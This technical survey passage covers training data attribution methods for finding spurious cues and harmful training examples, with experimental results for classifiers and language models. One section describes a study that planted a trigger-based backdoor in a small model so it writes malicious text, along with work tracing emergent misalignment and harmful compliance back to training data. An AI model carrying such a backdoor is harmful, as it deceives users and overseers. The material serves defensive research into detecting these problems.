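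Even if the engineer suspects the tag, counterexamples are hard to collect because they are scarce in ordinary held-out data for the same reason as in training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that when the validation set had very few minority-group examples, accuracy averaged over the groups was a poor guide to test accuracy.

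Validation examples borrowed from another dataset differ from the training set in more than the spurious cue. When Min and colleagues took their short-answer pairs from another dataset, which had different kinds of prompts and used answers from a newer model, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. Similarly, images of untagged arthritic knees borrowed from another hospital would come from a different scanner and different patients.

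An engineer who suspects no particular cue could use all the network's errors as the validation set. That set would probably contain many counterexamples, but also mislabeled films and films that are hard for reasons unrelated to any cue. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the gradient of the ordinary loss is 1 − p times as long as the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so the ordinary loss gives the worst errors the most weight. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the log-odds for most of its classification experiments because some targets work better than others in practice. For a single validation example, both targets rank the training examples the same way. For a set, averaging the log-odds removes the extra weight on errors, which reduces the influence of both mislabeled films and real counterexamples.

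### Contrast with a near-identical wrong output

Text generation needs a more precise target than the loss on the whole output. If a model summarizes an article about England's football team and writes "China" instead of "England", most of the summary is still right. The loss on the summary covers every word, so a training example can get a large score because it helped the model learn about football or grammar, even if it didn't contribute to the error.

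Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, have a person correct the model's output with as few changes as possible, and then compare the two versions. In the sign convention used here, the contrastive score is

s_contrast(z) = s(z; correct output) − s(z; wrong output).

A negative score means z favors the wrong output over the correct one. Ladhak and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so suspect examples get high scores.

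The subtraction removes what the two outputs share. A language model's loss on a sentence is the sum of its losses on each word, given the words before it. Suppose the correct summary says a boat washed up on a beach in Wales, and the wrong one puts the beach in Scotland. Every word before the place name has the same loss and gradient in both versions, so these cancel exactly. The words after it have similar gradients, which mostly cancel. This leaves mainly the gradient for preferring "Wales" to "Scotland".

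Contrast also addresses a problem in text generation, where making the correct output more likely need not make the wrong one less likely, because the added probability can come from many other outputs. In a two-class classifier, raising the probability of one label always lowers that of the other. If p is the probability of the correct label and m is its log-odds, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇m and that of the contrast is −∇m. Both point in the same direction, so for a single image the contrast doesn't change the ranking of training examples. Ladhak and colleagues likewise consider it unnecessary for binary classification.

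For the knee network, a more useful pair would differ in the input, such as the same film with and without the tag. The difference between the two predictions measures the network's reliance on the tag, but the engineer has to know about the tag to make the pair. In the ridge model, the inputs (1, 2) and (1, −2) share the core feature, and their predictions differ by four times the cue's weight, or 0.33. The estimated effect of removing an aligned example is to shrink this difference by 0.006, while removing the counterexample would widen it by an estimated 0.29. The counterexample's score is now 51 times as large as an aligned example's, compared with about 400 times before, because the core feature no longer offsets the cue.

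To test their method, Ladhak and colleagues planted false place names in XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. For example, where both the article and its summary mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary with 50% probability. They did this for four pairs of places, each affecting between 0.35% and 1.17% of the training data. After training a model, they took five of its false summaries for each pair, corrected the place names, and ranked the training examples.

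The full method replaces gradient multiplication with a comparison between two copies of the model, one trained for a few steps on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones. It measures how much higher each training example's loss is under the first copy. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the 500 most suspicious examples from the 500 least suspicious, and uses that classifier to score all the data.

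The full method reached a mean average precision of 93.15, where 100 means that every planted example ranks ahead of all the others. BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 12.91, and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over the course of training, reached 3.21. For the swap of London and Belfast, Ladhak and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time. Average precision fell from 96.40 to 86.47 without the classifier, and to 17.72 when they removed the contrast too, so the contrast accounted for most of the gain.

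The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. Summaries from a model trained on *New York Times* articles named people who were not in the article 18.05% of the time. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 such summaries, removed the 50,000 most suspicious training examples and retrained, which reduced the rate to 5.24%. Removing the same number with TracIn reduced it only to 17.86%.

In all these experiments, though, the method was used to look for training examples with false content. Aligned examples are usually correct, and Ladhak and colleagues say it is unclear whether removing examples would help when a model's errors come from spurious patterns.

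Dai and colleagues used a contrast target to find something closer to a pattern learned from correct data. They paired sentences that differ only in whether they obey a grammatical rule, such as one in which adults "noticed themselves" and one in which they "noticed herself". If m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, the loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). This loss gives little weight to pairs the model already gets confidently right. They averaged it over hundreds of pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena.

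Dai and colleagues then set aside the training sentences that directly showed a phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. Accuracy on new pairs fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences were specific to each phenomenon. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did. Dai and colleagues did not try a target without contrast, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that contrast was essential for two grammatical phenomena and made little difference for two others.

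Writing matched pairs takes work, and for a behavior like giving harmful advice there may be no natural pair. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model answer each of 44 questions ten times and uses another language model to score how harmful each answer is. It subtracts the question's average score from each answer's score and weights the answer's gradient by the result. More harmful and less harmful answers then count in opposite directions. Features common to all ten answers, such as being in English, cancel, but a feature that happens to correlate with the scores, such as length, would not.

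One test of data attribution used a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad career advice, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The model gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Retraining without the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and retraining without the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference. All the training examples were bad advice, so the influence scores reflected differences between examples that a simple filter would have treated as equally bad.

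### A direction for a concept

*Concept Influence* replaces the output with something inside the model. At a given layer, the model represents an input x as a list of numbers, its activations a(x). Researchers can often find a direction v in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept, for example by training a linear classifier, or probe, to tell activations with the concept from those without it. The dot product v · a(x) then measures how strongly the concept is present, and its gradient with respect to the parameters gives the score:

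s_v(z) = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

A negative score means that training on z strengthens the concept. The target still requires an input x, so the choice of examples still matters, but incidental details of x matter less because they affect the score only through their effect along v. For the answer about revenge, attribution with this target found training data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime instead of tax relief.

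The score takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function. *Concept Influence* derives two versions that need less. Let J_x be the matrix of derivatives of the activations at x with respect to the parameters, and let r be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the score is vᵀJ_x H⁻¹ J_zᵀ r. Replacing H with the identity matrix, and then replacing J_x J_zᵀ with the identity too, leaves vᵀr.

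Lowering the loss on z moves the activations along −r, roughly from those of the model's own answer toward those of the training answer. Projection Difference replaces −r with the training answer's activations minus those of the model's own answer. Vector Filter uses only the training answer's activations. Both methods reverse the sign, so a high value means the example strengthens the concept. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 training examples, excluding the time to estimate and invert the curvature.

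| Method | What it computes | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | ∇ℓ(z_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | v · (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)) | 142 |
| Vector Filter | v · a(training answer) | 57 |

These simplifications are drastic, so the rankings need to be tested to see whether they are still useful. *Concept Influence* fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was normal and half was bad. It ranked the examples by their effect on a direction for "evil", removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had another model judge the retrained model's answers.

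Selecting examples by the full concept score changed the behavior more than selecting them by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on selected examples could also make the model worse than training on everything. For insecure code, the "evil" score was about 1% with the full dataset and around 10% with the most influential subset in the *Concept Influence* selection experiment. The versions that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the math problems, where a wrong answer does not look evil even if training on many such answers changes how the model behaves.

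These datasets contain bad behavior rather than classic shortcuts. The bad half is harmful whatever else is in the data, whereas a hospital tag is a problem only because it correlates with the label. A direction for "hospital tag" might retrieve every tagged film, including those of healthy knees, which reduce the network's reliance on the tag. Training the probe would also require films with and without the tag, so the engineer would already have to know about it.

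*Concept Influence* avoids this requirement in one small experiment. It trained a tiny story-writing model to produce malicious text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then compared the model's internal features before and after this training. It used the new features as concept directions, without any knowledge of the trigger. The best set of features ranked the malicious training examples with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. This might work for a cue that a model picks up during fine-tuning, if an earlier version of the model is available for comparison.

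Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a case that is closer to a shortcut and was not planted. After training on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the language model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the change in activations between the old refusals and the new answers, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction.

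Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. A gradient-based method reduced it less and took about ten times as much computation, though it did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so here too the method had found bad labels. To build the direction, the researchers needed 150 prompts that already triggered the behavior.

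## Removing or rewriting the flagged examples

After scoring the training examples, an engineer can delete the most harmful ones and retrain the network. This also tests the scores, because a network that learned a cue from certain examples should rely on it less when retrained without them. However, deleting bad data can also improve a network for reasons unrelated to the cue.

### Deleting examples by their effect on each group

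Jain and colleagues designed D3M for cases where group labels are available for a validation set but not for the much larger training set. One of their tests is CelebA-Age, in which a network judges from a photograph whether a celebrity is young or old. Young women and old men account for about 40,000 of the training images, and young men and old women for 10,000, so gender is a spurious cue for age.

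D3M has five steps:

1. Compute the TRAK score τ(z)_i of every training example i for every validation example z. Adding up the scores of any subset of the training data approximates the log-odds that a model trained on that subset would give to the correct label of z.
2. Average the scores over the validation examples in each group g. This gives τ(g)_i, the effect of example i on that group.
3. Combine the groups into one score, A_i = Σ_g w_g τ(g)_i. The weight w_g is exp(ℓ_g) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over all groups, where ℓ_g is the original model's average loss on group g.
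4. Remove every training example with a negative A_i.
5. Retrain on the rest.

Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 1.0 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. A photograph that scores −3 for the first group and +5 for the second gets A = −0.52, so D3M removes it, although a plain average of +1 would have kept it. The weighting is fairly mild, since one extra unit of loss multiplies a group's weight by only about 2.7. Jain and colleagues could have sharpened it by multiplying the losses by a constant above 1, but they kept the constant at 1 rather than tuning it.

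A rule based on the sign of the score works only if the aligned examples differ from each other. In the ridge model all nine are identical, so the rule would remove either none or all of them, and removing all of them makes the model learn the cue in reverse. Real photographs differ, so D3M can remove some aligned examples and keep others.

The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, that Jain and colleagues measured for D3M and the methods they compared it with. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. DFR (deep feature reweighting) refits only the last layer of a trained network on balanced data. Reweighting draws equally often from every group, and subsampling discards examples until the groups are the same size. Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss on the worst group.

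| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
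| Subsampling | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

Among the methods that need group labels only for validation, D3M did best on every dataset except Waterbirds, where DFR did better. DFR has an advantage there because it trains directly on the validation set, which contains 133 examples from the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set.

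The competing methods' Waterbirds results depend heavily on the setup. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, list 86.7% for JTT and 86.0% for Group DRO, well above the figures in Jain and colleagues' table. Jain and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for every method. Their table is good evidence that D3M improves on ordinary training, but weaker evidence that it beats the competing methods.

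Losses in other groups also partly offset the improvement. On CelebA-Age, the worst group gained 19 points, which alone would have raised the average of the four groups' accuracies by almost five points. The average rose only from 78.0% to 81.1%, so the other three groups must have lost more than six points combined.

Balancing CelebA-Age would require discarding 30,000 images from the majority groups. D3M debiased the network by removing about 10,000, and removing the same number of majority images at random helped less. Some aligned images therefore do more harm than others, and D3M's scores can identify them.

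### Finding the groups from the scores

D3M still requires someone to name the cue and label the validation set. AUTO-D3M tries to infer the groups instead. No method can do this in general, because one could always put all of a model's errors into one group, which would then have zero accuracy. Jain and colleagues therefore assume that the groups worth finding depend on different training examples than the rest of the data.

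For each class, AUTO-D3M arranges the TRAK scores in a matrix with one row per validation example and one column per training example. It then finds the matrix's top principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most, and splits the validation examples by their position along it. The cutoff puts 35% of the class in the group where the model does worse. D3M then runs as before, with these groups in place of labeled ones.

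In the knee network, the healthy knees with a tag might depend mainly on the few tagged healthy knees in the training set, while the other healthy knees depend on the many ordinary films. If this were the largest difference among the healthy knees, the first component would separate the two groups, and an engineer could notice the tag by comparing the films at its two ends.

AUTO-D3M matched D3M on CelebA-Age and came within about six points of it on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds. For the MultiNLI result of 75.0%, Jain and colleagues inspected the components and chose one that separated sentence pairs with negation words from those without, instead of taking the first component. They already knew that negation was the cue, so this result does not show that the method can find it unaided.

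ImageNet, a large collection of photographs without group labels, is a better test of discovery. Jain and colleagues looked at the images at each end of the first component for seven of its classes, and in each case they could describe the difference. For the tench, a fish, the images at one end had people in them and those at the other did not. They then retrained, once with AUTO-D3M's own groups and once with groups they had labeled by hand from these descriptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for four classes.

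| Class | What divides the images | Ordinary training | AUTO-D3M | D3M with hand-labeled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat or not | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Tench | Person present or not | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet stayed within 0.3 points of its original 64.0%. This test is closer than the others to the situation of an engineer who does not know the cue, but a person still had to interpret the images. The groups also matched ones that other researchers had already found in these classes. Each class has only 50 test images, so accuracies within these classes are imprecise.

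### Label errors among the deleted images

Jain and colleagues looked at the deleted images to learn what they had taught the network, since higher worst-group accuracy does not show this. Using CelebA's labels for many other attributes, they averaged A_i over every combination of an age label and an attribute. The averages were most negative for young people with gray or blond hair and for old people with a five o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Since most people with stubble or sideburns are men, many of these images labeled "old" were probably aligned examples.

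Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues report in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, the conference version of the paper, that "a large fraction" of the images in these subpopulations had labeling errors. Their only specific example is platinum blond hair labeled as gray. The network never sees the hair label, so that error could not have misled it. They do not count how many age labels were wrong, but such errors would be unsurprising because CelebA's labels are known to be unreliable, as Delzer and Bender point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

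Accuracy may have risen because D3M removed images that taught the network to use gender, or because it removed mislabeled images, which would help even without a spurious cue. *Better than Balancing*, an earlier paper on the approach, describes the removed examples as driving reliance on the spurious correlation, but worst-group accuracy alone cannot establish this. To separate the two explanations, one could correct the labels first and measure how much D3M still raises accuracy, or change the cue in test images and compare the predictions of networks trained before and after the deletions.

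Both explanations can also apply to the same image. For example, a dataset may label a young man as old. His face contradicts the label, and his gender is the main feature in the picture that fits it. The network can fit this image only by memorizing it or by relying more on gender, so the image is mislabeled and also strongly reinforces the cue. Deleting it helps, but correcting the label would help more, because it would add a counterexample to the cue, and the dataset has few of them.

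A method that improves accuracy mainly by finding wrong labels might leave the tagged, arthritic knees in place, since their labels are correct.

Jain and colleagues also tried deleting the five worst subpopulations. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age from 56.7% to 68.4%, about 60% of the gain from deleting individual images. An engineer can describe and check such a deletion, but it discards good images along with bad ones. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing these five subpopulations without comparing the result to deleting five others of similar size.

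### Hard examples that carry the cue

Mulchandani and Kim tested more directly which aligned examples teach a cue, by planting one in examples they chose. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 without the cue and measured each image's difficulty by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label early in training. They then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network.

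To measure reliance on the line, they added it to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. The network assigned almost none of them to the first class when the line had been in the 100 easiest images, and almost all when it had been in the 100 hardest. With the line in the easiest images, the network used it early in training but later stopped.

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment on MultiNLI after removing every example with a negation word. They added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradiction examples and tested on other examples ending in the same word:

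| Where "never" appeared in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% |
| In the 100 easiest contradiction examples | 55.2% |
| In the 100 hardest contradiction examples | 1.0% |

Learning the cue does little to reduce a network's error on an example it already classifies correctly from the real features. If those features are hard to learn, the error stays large and learning the cue is an easy way to lower it. This fits the influence formula, in which an example's gradient grows with the model's error on it.

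These results qualify the idea that responsibility for a common cue is spread over many examples. The aligned examples in the ridge model share responsibility equally only because they are identical. In a real dataset, a few hard examples may be responsible for most of the effect. Mulchandani and Kim found this with a classifier that learned to associate eyeglasses with men because no woman in its training set wore them. Leaving out the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved its accuracy on women with glasses, whereas leaving out as many as 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not greatly improve it.

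Label errors complicate these experiments too, since the 100 hardest images may include some with wrong labels.

Since hard examples matter most, an engineer who doesn't know the cue might delete the hardest examples in each class. This worked for Mulchandani and Kim when the cue was only slightly easier to learn than the real features. In that case, the examples with the cue were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, so deleting the hardest ones removed those that taught the network the cue. They tested this on the eyeglasses and on photographs of dog sleds, which a network confused with skis because both classes often show snow, people and trees.

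The same procedure can backfire when the cue is strong. The cue makes difficult aligned examples easy to fit, so the hardest examples are mostly ones without it. In the standard MultiNLI data, the easiest quarter of the examples contains almost half of those with the cue, and the hardest quarter contains only 15%. In such cases, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to delete the hardest examples only from the groups that carry the cue. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 75.9%.

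An engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag can't tell whether it is a weak or a strong cue, or whether deleting the hardest films is therefore safe. If the tag is a strong cue, these films would include the tagged healthy knees that the network most needs. Pruning by other criteria is also risky. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing algorithms for shrinking datasets to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers.

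The engineer also has to retrain from scratch. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes two attempts to remove the effect of examples with a planted cue from networks that had already learned it. One continued training without those examples for another 70 epochs, the same length as the original training. The other adjusted the parameters using an estimate of the examples' influence. After either attempt, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before on all three datasets.

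### Rewriting instead of deleting

One can rewrite a flagged example to change what the model learns from it, instead of deleting it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion and rewriting on the same influential examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions and responses, and studied how often the models declined to answer questions that have no known answer.

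The target was the average log-probability of a suitable refusal on 300 such questions. Luo and colleagues used influence functions with EK-FAC to pick the most helpful and the most harmful 2.5% of the training examples. They then retrained each model after deleting the chosen examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the instructions and replacing the responses. As a control, they did the same with random examples.

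Deleting influential examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses had much larger effects. Models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses answered. In both directions, rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones.

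Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with one of the models, this time for refusing unsafe requests. The table gives the model's scores on a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. With the data unchanged, it scored 0.792.

| Change to the chosen examples | Most helpful | Most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Given double weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
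| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the most helpful examples gave the same score as deleting the most harmful ones, although the influence scores predict opposite effects. For rewriting, the choice of examples mattered when the new responses were refusals. When the new responses complied, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage as rewriting the most helpful ones, though rewriting the helpful ones did more on a second benchmark, HarmBench. Rewriting responses as refusals also made the model reject more harmless requests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the most helpful examples this way, the model's score on a test of such requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

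Deletion may have had a weaker effect for Luo and colleagues than for D3M because they removed only 2.5% of their data, while D3M removed about a fifth of CelebA-Age. After the smaller deletion, similar examples left in the data may have sustained the behavior. Rewriting is less affected by this redundancy because it trains the model on a new response, but that also makes it a poor test of attribution. Luo and colleagues stress that influence functions do not predict the effect of rewriting, since the new response has a different gradient. A large effect shows that the example is a good place to intervene, not that its original response caused the behavior.

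Their method also requires a better response to write, and an example with a spurious cue may not have one. An image of an arthritic knee with a tag in it, for example, already has the right label. An engineer can instead edit the images, for instance by erasing the tag or by pasting it onto images of healthy knees to make counterexamples.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the methods Delzer and Bender tested, automates this kind of edit. For each image, a generator searches for a small, realistic change that flips the network's decision. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the network was probably responding to a spurious cue, and the edited image is added to the training set with its original label.

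In one test, the network had to recognize smiling faces, and a bold watermark appeared on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the others. CFKD raised the average of the four groups' accuracies from 51.3% to 79.6%. DFR reached 57.5% and Group DRO 56.3%, although both had the correct group labels. CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets but did not help on one set of tissue slides. In these tests, a network trained on unbiased data took the place of the expert. Bender is one of CFKD's developers. CFKD edits every image, so the results do not show whether influence scores would help choose which ones to edit.

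### Validation groups of two images

Most of these methods need validation examples from the minority groups, either to compute scores or to choose settings. Delzer and Bender made these examples very scarce, as they often are in medicine. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In those where the cue matched the label 98% of the time, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

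When a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. The more settings an engineer tries, the more likely one of them will get both images right by luck. This happened with a method that removes the cue's direction from a network's activations at a chosen layer. On a version of CelebA-Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the method acted on layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6.

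Larger groups did not fully solve the problem. In a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, size is a spurious cue for maturity. The version of this method that did best on the validation set had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images. A version that differed only in how it estimated the direction would have reached 81.1%.

DFR has few settings to choose, so it largely avoided this problem, but it had too little data to learn from. Delzer and Bender gave it a balanced subset of the training images, usually 32. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. Jain and colleagues gave DFR a separate validation set, which helps explain why it did much better in their tests.

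Delzer and Bender did not test D3M, but it would face the same shortage. Its scores for a minority group would be averages over two images, so their lighting or pose could affect which training examples it deletes. In a class with 100 validation images, AUTO-D3M's cutoff would also put 35 in the group where the model does worse, but at most two of these could belong to the real minority group.

Spectral relevance analysis, another method for finding groups without labels, performed poorly in these conditions. It clusters saliency maps to find images that the network classifies in similar ways. On the watermarked faces, it assigned 30 images to one of the minority groups, but only six belonged there. On one set of tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture instead of by the color difference between the two hospitals. The bar appeared in only one class,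 so it was another possible spurious cue, one that Delzer and Bender had not planned to study.

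## Combining token saliency with example scores in text

Influence scores rank whole training texts, so they do not show which words made a text influential. A researcher who already suspects a cue can still check whether the top-ranked texts contain it unusually often.

### Checking a ranking for word overlap

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, did this for word overlap in natural language inference. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment). They scored the training pairs against one test pair at a time, using the loss on the model's predicted label as the validation target. A helpful example here is therefore one that supports the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

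They first checked the scores by retraining. Leaving out the most helpful 10% of the training pairs lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while leaving out a random 10% made almost no difference.

To test whether the model relies on word overlap, they used 30 test pairs from HANS, in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and 50 ordinary pairs from MultiNLI. For each test pair, they plotted the word overlap of every training pair against its influence score and fitted a quadratic curve. If the model uses overlap, then overlap should be high among both the most helpful and the most harmful training pairs, which makes the curve U-shaped and its quadratic coefficient positive. They also negated the second sentence in the HANS pairs labeled as entailment, because negation words tend to occur with the opposite label. The table gives the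 average coefficients, multiplied by 1,000.

| Test pairs | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, model predicts no entailment | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, before adding a negation | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS, after adding a negation | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The overlap coefficient was about five times as large for HANS pairs as for ordinary ones, and adding a negation reduced it sharply. But it was no smaller when the model predicted no entailment, even though overlap favors predicting entailment. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still recognized the overlap in these pairs. Another possible explanation is that influence functions tend to return training pairs that resemble the test pair, and every HANS pair has complete overlap. The coefficient therefore doesn't show whether overlap decided the prediction. Han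 and colleagues say that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

They also knew which cues to measure, since other researchers had already reported both. Fitting the curve requires measuring the cue in every training pair, so the method can't find a cue that nobody has thought of.

Token saliency agreed with influence scores in sentiment analysis but not in natural language inference, so it could not substitute for them there. In sentiment analysis, training sentences that contained the test sentence's most salient word tended to be more influential. In natural language inference, deleting the word in the test pair that counted most strongly against the model's prediction replaced about two thirds of the ten most influential training pairs, while deleting the word that most supported the prediction replaced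 just over half. Han and colleagues suspect that scores for single words suit tasks where single words indicate the answer, but not tasks that depend on how words in two sentences relate.

Whether a ranking reveals overlap also depends on the example score. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) took HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly marked as entailment and measured the average overlap in the ten highest-ranked training pairs. It was 0.40 for random pairs, 0.44 for plain influence functions, and 0.56 for both relative influence and gradient cosine. Choosing the training pairs whose internal representations were closest to the test pair's gave 0.57. Plain influence thus barely detected a cue that Han and colleagues had found with it. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Han and colleagues fitted their curve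 to all the training pairs, and Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues computed influence from BERT's last layer only. Using only that layer took less than a hundredth of a second per test example, compared with about five minutes for the top five layers.

### Tracing a salient word back to training words

In *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) first find the most salient word in a test input, then compute each training example's influence on that word's saliency. The influence formula applies because the saliency is itself a gradient that depends on the model's parameters. The resulting scores show which training examples led the model to respond to that word. To find the responsible word within a training example, they replace each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measure how much the example's influence changes.

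One test sentence says that the best way to hope for any enjoyment of a film is to lower one's expectations. A sentiment classifier labeled it positive because of the word "best". The influential training examples included "another best of the year selection", where "best" is praise. The model had apparently not learned to tell the two uses apart.

This procedure starts from a word in the test input, so, like saliency, it misses cues that the input lacks and patterns such as word overlap.

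### Training-feature attribution

In their later paper on detecting artifacts, Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead look for important tokens directly in the influential training examples. They call this training-feature attribution (TFA), and Bacha and George have since adapted it to images. For text, the procedure has five steps:

1. Build a validation set, either from ordinary held-out examples or from a small number of deliberately difficult ones.
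2. Score every training example against each validation example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use either relative influence or similarity, meaning the closeness of the two examples' representations in the last layer.
3. Score the tokens in the highest- and lowest-ranked training examples. The basic method is to take the gradient of the example's influence score with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model, and average its entries. Integrated gradients, an alternative, averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
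4. For a granular cue, take the top token from each of these training examples and count which tokens come up most often. For an abstract cue, inspect heatmaps of the examples and look for a pattern.
5. Edit the suspected cue in validation inputs and see whether the predictions change.

A variant replaces the token gradients in step 3 with a simple classifier that learns to distinguish the most influential training examples from the least influential, based only on which words they contain. Words with large weights in this classifier are associated with high influence.

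The ridge model from earlier sections shows what different token scores measure, with its two features in place of tokens. Against a counterexample, each aligned training example scores −0.00027. One can divide this score between the two features, take its gradient as in step 3, or set a feature to zero and see what changes, as Meng and colleagues do with words:

| Feature score | Core feature | Cue |
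|---|---|---|
| Share of the example's score | +0.0065 | −0.0067 |
| Gradient of the example's score | +0.0110 | −0.0029 |
| Example's score minus its score with the feature set to zero | +0.122 | −0.030 |

All three correctly give the cue a negative sign, since the cue makes this example harmful. But the gradient and the deletion give the core feature the larger score, because changing a feature also changes the model's error on the example. An engineer who highlighted the largest scores regardless of sign would highlight the core feature instead of the cue.

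Averaging the entries of a token's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, preserves a sign. This sign is harder to interpret than the one in the ridge model because it indicates the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to adding or removing the word.

### Ratings in film reviews and overlapping words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested TFA on two known cues. The first was the ratings that some IMDB reviewers include in their text. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating. They then edited the ratings to confirm that the model relied on them. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, reversing it (turning a 1 into a 9, for example) changed 34%, and replacing it with the most extreme contrary rating changed 38%. The model could usually classify a review without the rating,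 but a contradictory rating often outweighed the rest of the text. They scored each method by how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among its top five tokens.

The second cue was word overlap, tested on HANS pairs that the model had wrongly marked as entailment. A method succeeded if the token it ranked highest in an influential training pair appeared in both sentences of that pair. This criterion would not work for saliency on the test pair, because the overlap there is complete.

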